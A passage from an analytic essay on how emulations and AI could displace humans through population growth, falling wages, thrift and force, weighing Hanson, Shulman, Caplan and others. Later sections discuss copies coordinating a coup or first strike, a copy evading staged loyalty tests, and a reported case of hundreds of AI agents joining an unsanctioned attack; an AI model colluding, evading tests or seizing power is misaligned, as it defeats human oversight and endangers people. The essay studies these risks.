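| Amish | 2025–2026 | 410,955 to 421,200 | 28 years |
| Haredim in Israel | 2009–2025 | 750,000 to 1,452,350 | 17 years |

Amish growth may be slowing, but the last Amish row covers only one year, and the count is an estimate compiled from almanacs, newsletters and local informants. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, warned that people often quote Amish doubling times without giving a source. A later study, *How Do I Count Thee?*, calculated doubling times from the numbers of settlements, households, church districts and ordained men, and most were within a few years of 20 years.

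Retention explains much of this growth. Amish families have on average five or more children, and at least 85% of the children join the church. That makes p × F about 2.1, so the group slightly more than doubles each generation. With families of that size, it would keep growing unless more than 60% of its children left. The Haredim also lose few members compared with their growth. The Israel Democracy Institute expects about 420,000 people to leave Haredi society between 2017 and 2067, and 176,000 to join.

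The two groups together number about 1.9 million. To reach 10 billion, they would need a little over 12 doublings, which would take about 250 years at Hanson's rate and 350 years at the slowest rate in the table. So his "few centuries" is correct as arithmetic. It is much less clear that they can sustain this growth for that long, since the Amish have doubled only about six times since 1900.

Haredi fertility has already fallen, from 7.5 births per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023, according to Cahaner and Malach. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, attribute the decline to the cost of living and to changes in women's lives, including more demanding jobs. They count only 1.31 million Haredim, using an algorithm that identifies them in government records.

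The Israel Democracy Institute expects almost one in four Israelis to be Haredi by 2050 (Tercatin, *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*), while the Haredi Institute for Public Affairs forecasts 20% to 22% by 2065 (Ynet, *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*). Such a large disagreement about the next few decades in one small country suggests that any forecast for the world in 2300 is extremely uncertain.

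As these groups grew, the conditions that make them grow would also change. Cahaner and Malach partly credit modern medicine and living standards for Haredi growth, yet only 54% of Haredi men work, and Haredi households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. A group that makes up 14% of a country can rely on everyone else to staff the hospitals and the army. At 90% it would have to staff them itself, and the extra schooling and work might well reduce its fertility. The Amish would run short of farmland long before they reached a billion. Hanson himself expects that a civilisation built by these groups could later suffer the same cultural drift as ours.

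Even so, one group of biological humans can displace another just by growing faster. The two main Haredi parties raised their share of the Israeli vote from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022, largely because there were more Haredi voters. If this continued for three centuries, today's majority could lose most of its influence without a coup or any digital minds.

### From present energy use to the Sun's output

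Population is only one measure of expansion, and energy use gives a clearer idea of how far growth could go. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Getting from one to the other takes

log2(3.8 × 10^26 / 2 × 10^13) ≈ 44 doublings

The first 13 doublings would raise human energy use to about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The remaining 31 would require collectors in space.

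| Growth in energy use | Years to match the sunlight reaching Earth | Years to match the Sun's whole output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% a year | 910 | 3,100 |
| Doubling every 20 years | 260 | 880 |
| Doubling every year | 13 | 44 |

The ceiling is the same in every row because it depends on the Sun, not on who collects its light. A difference of 3,000 years is tiny compared with the billions of years the Sun has left, but it matters a great deal to anyone who might want to change course on the way, because 3,100 years is about a hundred human generations and 44 years is less than two.

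The calculation assumes that growth never pauses, that somebody can build collectors around the whole Sun, and that somebody wants to. The last assumption is doubtful if the human population is shrinking. If each person kept using about 2,400 watts, as today, it would take around 1.6 × 10^23 people to use the Sun's entire output. If the population stayed at 10 billion, each person would have 1,900 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. It is hard to imagine what most people would do with that much power, though a few ambitious owners might find a use for it.

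The fastest row could also apply to biological humans. In the machine case, human owners whose robots doubled the number of solar collectors every year would reach the same ceiling in the same 44 years. The owners might run out of uses for the energy, though, whereas a digital population could keep growing to use it.

### Faster biological reproduction

Technology might also speed up human reproduction. An artificial womb, a device that carries a fetus outside the body, would remove the burden of pregnancy and the limit on how many children one woman can bear. In principle, a couple could have fifty children, or a government could commission a million.

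But pregnancy is not the main limit on population growth today. Most couples in low-fertility countries could have more children than they do, and artificial wombs would not give them more living space or free time. The technology might raise fertility somewhat by helping people who want children but cannot carry them. Rapid growth would return only if a group or state were determined to use artificial wombs on a large scale.

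Such a group would soon run short of adults. If nobody died, the people over 20 today would be everyone who was alive 20 years ago. So in a population that doubles every D years, the share of people over 20 is roughly 2^(−20/D). For the Haredim, with a doubling time of 17 years, this formula gives 56% under 20, close to the 57% that Cahaner and Malach report. The next table applies the formula to faster growth, assuming that parents have all their children at age 20.

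| Doubling time | Children per couple | People under 20 for each adult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 4 | 1 |
| 10 years | 8 | 3 |
| 5 years | 32 | 15 |
| 1 year | about 2 million | about 1 million |

Doubling the population every ten years looks possible for a very committed society with good machines. Doubling it every five years would leave each adult with 15 young people to support. That would cost $180,000 a year at the lower of Sotala's two figures for raising an American child, about $12,000 a year. Biological humans could not double their population every year, as a digital population could if its hardware grew that fast.

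Robots could do much of the feeding, cleaning and teaching, so the shortage of adults is not an absolute limit. But robots can't make children grow up faster. Even if a government started a billion pregnancies in artificial wombs tomorrow, it would wait about two decades for the first new engineer, or perhaps a few years less with better teaching.

A state that raised millions of children to increase its population would also need enough of them to raise many children themselves, and people who grew up with 31 siblings might decide to have only two.

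## Wages, living costs and ownership

Digital minds might come to own most of the world without stealing any of it, by working for less than a human needs to live on and then saving more of their wealth than human owners do. Economists have worked out the argument about wages in some detail. The argument about saving is simpler, but it depends on how digital minds would behave, which nobody knows.

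### How copying lowers wages

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. She might well agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which requires the copy to be able to earn some minimum income. If lawyers earn much more than that, she could agree even to a copy that starts in debt for its own hardware, because it could repay the debt from its wages.

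Each copy adds another lawyer to the market and pushes pay down a little. Suppose human contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, and this emulation finds life worth living on $5,000 a year, including the cost of her hardware. Making a copy would be very profitable when pay is $150,000 and still profitable at $20,000, so she and her lenders would keep making copies until pay was close to $5,000. By then there would be many more contract lawyers, most of them copies of her, and the human lawyers would have had to find other work.

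Most emulations could refuse these terms without changing the result. Hanson's argument requires only that a small minority accept, as long as its members are too numerous to agree to keep wages high.

Wages would stop falling when no capable emulation thought a copy worth making at the going rate, or when workers could not get by on less. Hanson thinks the fall would stop early if everyone held the values most people hold now, since few productive people would accept a bare living. But lenders would look for the few who would, and copies of those few would soon make up most of the workforce. He doesn't expect these workers to become as poor as possible, because rest and comfort are worth the expense if they keep a worker productive.

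Economists call this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib, calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans but accepts that it would fit minds that people can copy like software. Human wages have risen in recent centuries because output grew faster than population, but copying would let the number of digital minds grow faster than output.

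### A growth model with machine workers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds machine workers to a standard model of economic growth. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents give the importance of each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Hanson then sets

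L = H + U

where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace a human. An ordinary computer makes workers more productive, while a machine of the U kind competes with them.

A unit of computing has a price P, which falls at a steady rate f. To be worth buying, it must earn the interest rate I on that price and make up for its loss in value, which comes to (I + f) × P a year.

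In the complement phase, computers are so expensive that machine workers cost more than humans. Nobody builds them, so U is zero, and wages rise with output per person, as they have in recent history. The substitute phase begins when P has fallen far enough for companies to start building machine workers. A human then earns the same as a machine that does the same work, and that machine earns the same as any other computer. The human wage is therefore also (I + f) × P, and it falls as fast as computer prices.

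If technology grows at rate a and the human population at rate h, output grows at these rates:

complement phase: (a + αh + γf) / (1 − β − γ)

substitute phase: (a + (α + γ)f) / (1 − α − β − γ)

The second formula doesn't include human population growth because the workforce can now grow as fast as companies build computers. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. The first two rows of the table are his results, and the other two follow from his equations.

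| | Complement phase | Substitute phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Output doubles every | 16 years | 18 months |
| Wages | rise 2.8% a year | halve every two years |
| Number of workers, human and machine | grows 1.5% a year | doubles every ten months |

The result does not depend much on exactly how fast computer prices fall. If computing per dollar grows by 30% a year, as Shiller reports, computer prices halve every 2.6 years and output still grows by about 35% a year.

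The model also assumes, less plausibly, that companies can build any amount of capital instantly and that it never wears out. Hanson supported his growth rates with a separate projection from economic history, which gave a median date of around 2025 for an economy that doubles every year or two. The world economy is growing far more slowly than that. But he also left out factors that would speed up growth, such as machine researchers who improve technology faster.

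In a more gradual version, Hanson ranks jobs by how much better humans are at them than machines, and machines first take over the jobs where the human advantage is smallest. Human wages can then rise for a long time before they fall, and they might never fall if there are always jobs with a larger human advantage. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation, and wages may rise forever if there is always enough work too complex to automate.

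Customers might also insist on human waiters or priests. If such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05 for human labour, Hanson finds that human wages rise with output even in the substitute phase, and the economy doubles every 27 months. This could protect human incomes very well, but only if customers, who may not be human by then, keep spending a fixed share of a huge economy on services performed by humans.

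### Whether humans could live on their wages

Wages can fall and still cover what a person needs to survive. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below that level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning technology that can replace human workers in every task, whether or not it has aims of its own.

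Barnett's argument depends on inputs in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose that the production function has exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.35 for other capital and 0.05 for land, and that AGI multiplies the workforce by a thousand.

- If capital and technology stay the same, wages fall by 94%.
- If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only 29%, and a 41% improvement in technology makes up the loss.

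So wages could crash early if companies can add AGI workers much faster than they can build railways and factories. If capital keeps up, scarce land lowers wages slowly, and better technology can offset this for a long time. Barnett doesn't think it can do so forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When technology stops improving, more workers mean lower wages, as they did before the Industrial Revolution.

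In a purely human economy, wages cannot stay below human subsistence, because workers would die and labour would become scarce. AGI replaces this minimum with the cost of running an AGI, which could be much lower.

A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but argues that it implies only that humans would have something to sell, not that they would earn enough from it to buy sufficient food.

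Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is much more optimistic about wages. In his model, human work is worth the computing power it saves. If a machine would need 10^17 operations a second to replace a nurse, her wage equals the value of that much computing. He finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. If each person alive today could replace 10^17 operations a second, and the world's computers could perform 10^30, human labour would earn less than 0.1% of world income.

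Restrepo and Hanson disagree mainly about what happens to the value of computing. In Restrepo's model the value of a unit of computing settles at a fixed level, so wages settle too, whereas in Hanson's computing gets cheaper every year and wages fall with it. Restrepo also leaves out any scarce input like Barnett's land. His result looks plausible while energy and data-centre sites are plentiful, but Barnett's looks more plausible once they run short.

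### What each kind of mind needs

A human body runs on about 100 watts of food energy, but a human also needs a home, heating, medicine and much else. A digital mind needs electricity, cooling, replacement hardware and a little space in a building.

The electricity alone for a digital mind could be very cheap or ruinously expensive. Shiller's estimate of the cost of powering AI chips gives an upper limit on the electricity cost of running one mind at human speed.

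| What one mind needs | FLOP/s | Electricity per year, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As much as a small language model | 1.4 × 10^12 | $1.40 |
| As much as a human brain, on Carlsmith's estimate | 10^15 | $1,000 |
| As much as a detailed emulation | 10^19 | $10 million |

Because the chips cost extra, an emulated lawyer on today's hardware would be far more expensive than a human one. If her costs fell at the pace Shiller reports for computing, they would take about 26 years to drop from $10 million to $10,000. A designed AI could undercut humans much sooner if a small enough program could do the work.

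At the other extreme, Hanson calculated in a 1994 essay that an emulation using nanomechanical computers, which nobody has built, could live in a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, run about 260 times faster than a human, and use 16 watts. Billions could live and work in one high-rise. But a billion of them would use 16 gigawatts, the output of about sixteen large nuclear reactors, and the building would have to get rid of all of it as heat. They would run short of power and cooling long before they ran short of floor space.

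Humans and digital minds would compete much more for energy than for houses. Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while" (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Q&A with Robin Hanson*).

The competition could still affect food, because land that grows wheat can also hold solar panels. The world has roughly a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Panels on that much land might supply an average of 20 kilowatts, enough to run 1,250 of Hanson's tiny emulations. If their work were worth more than the wheat, their employer could outbid the farmer for the land. Barnett describes a similar future in which computers push up the price of land until a human can't earn enough to eat.

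The economist Anton Korinek warns in Darden Ideas to Action's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* that either superintelligent machines or artificially enhanced humans might take a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence. One proposal, in Darden Ideas to Action's *AI and the Future of Work*, is to give humans permanent rights to use some land and energy. A person with such a right to a farm could keep using it without having to outbid a data centre for the land.

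### Humans as owners

Low wages would not make humans poor if they owned enough other assets. Caplan, at Econlib (2011), sums up the prospect as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who expected humanity to keep getting richer. Robots would have only their wages, while humans would also have land, capital and the robots.

Hanson's growth model supports this as long as humans keep a constant share of capital. An average person might earn $50,000 from work and $10,000 from investments when the substitute phase begins. After ten years her wage would have halved five times, to about $1,600. Output would have grown 90-fold and the human population by 16%, so her investments would bring in about $775,000.

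Wealth is unevenly distributed. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, report that about 25% of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. Real estate, mostly people's own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. In 1994, Hanson recommended mutual funds and real estate as protection, but Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would be an especially bad investment, because it contributes nothing to making chips or robots and much of its value comes from being near other people and their jobs.

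People without capital would depend on relatives, charity or the state. Barnett remains broadly optimistic because he expects such income to be generous. Mechanize's *Life after work* also argues that people can prosper while their wages collapse, though Mechanize sells automation and has an interest in saying so. In these models, humans prosper as a group, but somebody would have to share out the wealth.

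### Who saves more

Human owners could get richer every year and still lose most of their share of the world. Suppose humans and digital minds earn the same return r on their wealth, and that humans consume 5% of their wealth a year while digital owners consume 1%. Human wealth grows at r − 5% and digital wealth at r − 1%. The ratio of human to digital wealth therefore shrinks by 4% a year, whatever r is, and halves in

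ln 2 / 0.04 ≈ 17 years

If humans start with 99% of all wealth and the return is 10%, the result is as follows.

| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth, as a multiple of the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 93% | 12 |
| 100 | 64% | 148 |
| 150 | 20% | about 1,800 |
| 200 | 3% | about 22,000 |

After 200 years in this scenario, humans are vastly richer than at the start but have almost no say in how the world uses its resources. They stay comfortable only while returns are high. At a return of 3%, human wealth would shrink by 2% a year and halve every 35 years. Returns would presumably fall once the economy ran short of energy and land, and all humans would then have to live on a 3% share.

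A thrifty group of humans could do the same to other humans. If one family consumed 1% of its wealth each year and everybody else consumed 5%, everybody else's wealth relative to the family's would halve in the same 17 years. Trammell and Patel predict this kind of divergence among human investors. They expect wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save most, take the right amount of risk, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. High birth rates would not be enough, since the Amish and the Haredim might come to outnumber everyone else and still own very little.

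Thrift has rarely lasted among humans, because sooner or later an heir spends the money. Digital minds might stay thrifty for longer, because an exact copy starts with the original's habits and a digital owner need not die. Trammell and Patel also think AIs may find it much easier than humans to commit to a policy. The difference is one of degree, since humans can set up trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital.

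But digital owners might well consume more than 1%. Hanson points out that interest rates seem smaller to a fast mind. At 100 times human speed, a 10% yearly return is about 0.1% per subjective year, which is a poor reward for waiting. A mind at that speed that spent 0.05% of its wealth per subjective year would spend 5% per calendar year, as much as the humans in the example. Biological humans could turn out to be the more patient investors. Some digital minds would presumably save more than others, though, and over time the savers would own most of the digital wealth.

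Returns might not be equal either. Trammell and Patel argue that large investors earn higher returns because they can buy into private companies and afford better advice. Humans would own nearly everything at the start, so this advantage would go to them at first, or at least to the richest of them.

Governments could also act on the ratio directly. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital and mention a minimum spending rate, such as the 5% a year that American foundations already face. Applying that minimum to all owners would keep the ratio in the example from falling. Capital can move to countries without the tax, so they think it would need strong international agreement. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that their case mixes several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, and who ends up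 paying a tax.

### Poor workers and rich lineages

The savings example fails if competition holds the wages of digital minds down to the cost of their hardware, because they would then have nothing left to save. Much of what they earn would go to repaying the loans that funded their creation, and the lenders could be human. On this view, a trillion digital workers would make human investors richer without displacing them as owners.

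How much digital workers could come to own depends on how far their wages exceed subsistence. Bayesian Investor, reviewing Hanson's book on emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016), asks whether emulations' wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at the higher figure. If digital workers' wages made up a quarter of world output, in line with Hanson's α, workers paid 1% above subsistence could save at most about 0.25% of world output each year. Workers paid 50% above subsistence could save more than 8%, which would soon make them major owners.

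Even at 1%, some digital minds would probably escape poverty. The first emulation with a rare skill could earn a high wage for years before others learned to compete with her. A family of copies could also limit its numbers to keep its wages up, and Hanson thinks some would. He expects selection to favour lineages that earn the highest long-term return rather than those that copy most freely, because a lineage that spends everything on copies ends up with little wealth and eventually few copies. A billion copies with $1,000 each would together own a trillion dollars.

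Competition makes it unlikely that the typical digital worker would be rich, but a few thrifty lineages could still accumulate enough wealth to displace human owners. Hanson tells readers that if they don't want to be copied many times, they should expect "a rich but marginalized lineage" of descendants.

### Owners of machines without aims

Hanson's equations are the same whether machine workers are autonomous and repay their own loans or are somebody's property. Output could therefore grow just as fast, and human wages could fall just as far, if the machines were owned. A mining company with a million mindless robots needs human miners as little as one that hires a million emulations.

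Robots without aims cannot save or invest for themselves, so everything they earn belongs to human owners, and the human share of wealth stays at 100%. Caplan similarly argues that robots without mental states would not consume wages. But an unconscious AI that could legally hold shares and steadily reinvested the dividends would still increase its share of wealth relative to human owners.

Even if digital minds owned nothing, a human with no capital might not be much better off. Trammell and Patel describe extreme inequality in that case. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution it is 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. After full automation, incomes would be at least as unequal as wealth, for which the American figure is 0.75. A few thousand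 families could own nearly everything, and to everyone else the outcome would look a lot like displacement by digital minds.

### Could the law keep wages up?

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's 1994 essay as a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg*. In a published email exchange with Hanson from 2006, he argued that mass unemployment and subsistence wages are political choices, since societies have banned serfdom and limited working hours and could do the same for emulations. He suggested a basic income, a 50-hour week, and a rule that emulations spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves. He also proposed limiting copying and slowing the transition.

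Hanson replies that he was forecasting, not recommending, and that he doesn't object to redistribution in principle, but he can't tell who the poor would be. Each copy of a popular worker has very little money, but her lineage may be the largest of all. Unemployed humans would have far higher incomes than any copy, and far higher living costs. If one counts each copy separately, a tax on emulations to support humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Hughes answers that "rich to poor" is clear enough as a principle, though he admits that the lineage problem is serious.

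Hanson argues that a minimum wage for emulations would be hard to enforce. He supposes that an emulation costs $1 a year to run and that the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. An emulation who starts a business with 10,000 workers would then owe them $1 million a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself instead, they cost $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers, and none of them will report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or know how many workers each product really requires. Hanson doubts that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level, which in this example would still be only about $10 a year.

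Hughes thinks monitoring could become much cheaper, as it did for traffic law with automatic speed cameras. That seems right for large data centres in a country that wants to enforce a wage floor for digital minds. It would not help if another country offered itself as a place without one, and Hanson and Hughes agree that a wage floor would need global governance.

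## Coordination among copies and seizure of power by force

Digital workers on subsistence wages would own very little, but they might run the power stations, the banks and the weapons. Whether they could use that position to take over depends on how well they acted together. Human coup plotters need help from thousands of people, any of whom might refuse, hesitate or go to the police. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies of a single mind could largely avoid this problem.

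### Keeping copies loyal

In Shulman's argument, somebody saves an emulation's complete state when her motives seem right. Testers put copies made from this file through long psychological examinations and staged temptations, and inspect the running software. If the copies pass, the file becomes a template, and every later copy starts with the loyalties that the tests found. Experience could still change a copy's mind, so each copy works for a limited time and then accepts deletion, and a fresh copy takes her place. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves like this for its shared aims.

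One round of tests on a template covers a million copies, whereas testing a human recruit reveals little about the next recruit, and the result may soon be out of date. But a mistake in testing the template also affects every copy. If an emulated spy guessed that a temptation was staged, she could resist it and wait for a real one, and all her copies would start with the same plan.

Copies might accept deletion for several reasons. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character. On that view, being replaced by a copy saved last night is no worse than forgetting what has happened since. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought or leaned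 towards thinking that the person dies. Other emulations might think deletion is death and accept it anyway, as a soldier might accept death for her country. Even an emulation who cared only about her own future copies would want them to care about each other, since fighting among them would harm her interests.

Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change as well, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Hanson thinks Shulman instead pictures a mind's values as a small file that takes almost no resources to store in every part of the system.

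Frequent replacement limits this drift, but it also limits learning. A detective replaced by a fresh copy every Monday would lose what she had learned about her suspects. She could leave notes for her replacement, but notes that passed on everything she had learned might also pass on her doubts about the government. Shulman allows for new templates, saved after a copy has learned something useful, but each would need new tests. A million identical guards need only one template, while a workforce with 10,000 specialities, each updated monthly, would need 120,000 rounds of testing a year. So keeping copies loyal seems to take much more testing when their work varies.

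### Whether loyal groups would outcompete others

Shulman next argues that willingness to be deleted makes a group more productive. Suppose an emulated proofreader works eight hours a day and checks 20 pages an hour on average, but 30 in her best hour. She checks 160 pages a day. If her employer instead loads a copy saved at her best, deletes it after an hour and loads another, around the clock, the same computer checks 720. Shulman expects a gain of this sort, perhaps severalfold, for any task that takes less than about an hour.

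He thinks experiments would bring larger gains in the long run. A superorganism could teach a million copies by different methods, make the most productive one the next template and delete the rest. It could also try software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery, though most of these changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Emulations who cared about their own survival would try to escape this treatment.

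If wages are close to subsistence, even a modestly more productive lineage can outbid others for hardware, so competition would price out emulations who refuse deletion. A country could forbid deletion, but Shulman expects it to fall behind countries that allow it. If economies doubled every few weeks, as he thinks possible, the most permissive country could soon be strong enough to disarm the others.

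Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of these gains at much lower cost. An emulation can agree, before she is copied, that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little food, and they didn't need devotion to a superorganism to live with that risk. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would cost little more. "When life is cheap, death can be cheap as well," Hanson says in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. The proofreader's employer needs copies who will accept living for an hour, which is a much smaller sacrifice than dying for the firm.

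Hanson also doubts that one template could do every job well. The copy that is best on average at nursing, welding and tax law may be worse at each than a specialist, and merging three specialists back into one mind may be hard. When an Econlib reader suggested running an emulated chef just long enough to get a recipe, Hanson answered that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

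Hanson's broadest objection is that larger groups tend to share values less closely. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and a team or firm shares them more closely than a nation. Successful organisations have often enforced loyalty in small groups, but much less in large ones. Even perfect agreement on values doesn't guarantee good coordination, because a million copies with the same values still have to work out who does what. He concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than humans do, but well short of a whole civilisation. In a later addition, he accepts that workers copied from the same intensely trained emulation would find it easier to agree on values and could coordinate "a bit better".

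Hanson's reply seems right for most of the economy. Shulman compares superorganisms with emulations who resist deletion, but superorganisms would also compete with emulations who had agreed by contract to live short lives. Those emulations would achieve much of the same productivity without the expense of keeping everyone's values identical.

Contracts depend on courts, which can't enforce them against someone who has seized power by force. Participants in a coup or a war have to trust each other without legal protection, so shared values matter far more there than in ordinary work. Superorganisms, meaning groups of copies that share values, could therefore be dangerous in an army even if they are rare in the market.

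### An army and police force of one mind

The tested copies Shulman describes could staff an entire army, police force and civil service, perhaps with one police copy for every resident. Such a force could defend a liberal constitution and stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, but it could also maintain what he calls an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

A rough calculation shows how much easier a secret plot would be. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, and each human soldier independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is

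0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose the soldiers are copies of one person who has a 1% chance of being the sort who would report it. If the copies all decide alike, the plot stays secret 99% of the time. Real cases would fall somewhere in between, since copies with different experiences would not always decide alike, and human soldiers influence each other.

Hanson's objections are weaker here than in the market. Guard duty varies less than the work of a whole economy, so a few dozen templates might be enough, and testing them would be affordable. The scale objection still partly applies, because a few dozen lineages with different commanders could come into conflict much as human factions do.

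Uniformity could also work against the plotters. If the template were a woman who would never fire on a crowd, her copies probably wouldn't either, and a would-be dictator could not search the ranks for a more willing soldier. An enemy who stole her file could also use the same kind of tests that established her loyalty to find ways to break it. He could try a million arguments, bribes and lies on copies of her until one worked, then use it on the real guards.

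In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined one unsanctioned attack. Hundreds of agents can therefore cooperate in something nobody asked them to do. About four in ten did not join, which counts against assuming that agents from one developer will all act alike. But an agent might stay out because it objected, was busy or never heard of the plan, and only an objector would be likely to warn anyone. Joining an attack also does not show that an agent would accept deletion for the group. The agents were not emulations, and nobody had selected them for loyalty, whereas the makers of Shulman's superorganisms would test for loyalty and discard the templates that failed. The finding is therefore weak evidence about those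 superorganisms.

The same methods could help rivals trust each other. Shulman describes two hostile states, each run by copies of a different person, that want to ban a dangerous technology. Each lets in inspection teams that include copies from both sides. The inspectors can send only short, public messages, and after each inspection their operators return them to an earlier saved state, so they retain no military secrets. Human inspectors' memories cannot be reset this way. With enough of these agreements, the two states could become a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top.

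### A first strike that costs the attacker 90%

Shulman also thinks superorganisms would be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by a superorganism and the other by individuals who care about their own survival. Either could completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

An attack that carries a 90% chance of death would make sense to an individual who cared only about staying alive if she was more than 90% sure that the enemy was about to strike. But a superorganism's priority is the success of its shared aims. The survivors have the same aims and much the same memories as the dead, and they can make new copies as they build new hardware. Shulman writes that the loss would be no worse for them than the deletions and replacements of an ordinary day.

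Recovery could also be fast. A population reduced to a tenth needs

log2(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings

to regain its old size. If hardware doubled every year, that would take a little over three years. A human population that doubled every 20 years would need 66. If the two powers were equal in size, one further doubling would give the superorganism as many members as both had before the war.

The example leaves out the damage to industry. A retaliatory strike that killed 90% of the copies would probably also destroy chip plants and power stations, and the superorganism might then need decades to recover. Its enemies would presumably target whatever it could not easily replace, so it would still have reason to fear a war.

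Shulman's contrast also depends less on loyalty than it first appears. If the individuals on the other side are also emulations, each with a recent backup in a distant vault, and they regard waking from a backup as survival, they too could accept the destruction of 90% of their running copies. The willingness to take huge losses could therefore spread well beyond superorganisms, to any digital population with good backups and this view of survival. Biological humans lack this reason to accept such losses because they cannot make backups.

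A superorganism of copies that didn't mind losing nine tenths of its members might never have to fight, because its threats would be very credible. A human government might give up territory or control of its weapons to avoid a war that only the other side could tolerate. But the superorganism would also need a reason to want the territory, and one copied from a contented monk might accept such losses calmly yet have no interest in conquest.

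### Would employers choose docile workers?

In his 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book, Bryan Caplan argues that emulations would pose no serious threat, even in the long run. Hanson expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people. Caplan suggests they would choose the most "robot-like", meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint.

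Without this selection, he thinks the danger would be severe. Hanson hopes that emulations would leave human property alone because they would depend on the same legal and financial systems, much as workers today do not rob the retired. Caplan replies that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over 100 generations would be

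1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

which gives his figure of around 40% per human year. The answer depends heavily on the invented 0.5%. At 0.05%, the yearly risk would be about 5%. Caplan also treats each generation as a fresh chance, although a hundred generations in one year would face much the same locks, weapons and human guards. Their long lives would give them more time to plan, but not a hundred separate opportunities.

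Selecting digital minds for docility would probably make rebellion less likely, since a person who has never wanted power is unlikely to try to seize it. But suppose a security company owns a million copies of a night guard who does whatever his supervisor tells him. The copies would never storm parliament on their own initiative, but they may well do it if the company's owner orders them to, whereas many of a million human guards would refuse. The risk then comes from the owner rather than the copies, and the owner needs far fewer willing accomplices than a dictator who relies on human forces.

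A reader of Caplan's review asked whether a small group of humans would control the emulations from the start and take the rewards. Hanson answered that control isn't always easy, citing how little control shareholders have over public companies. A docile workforce would still need managers who can plan and take initiative, and the best candidates might be less humble. An ambitious manager could then command the docile copies, whoever legally owned them.

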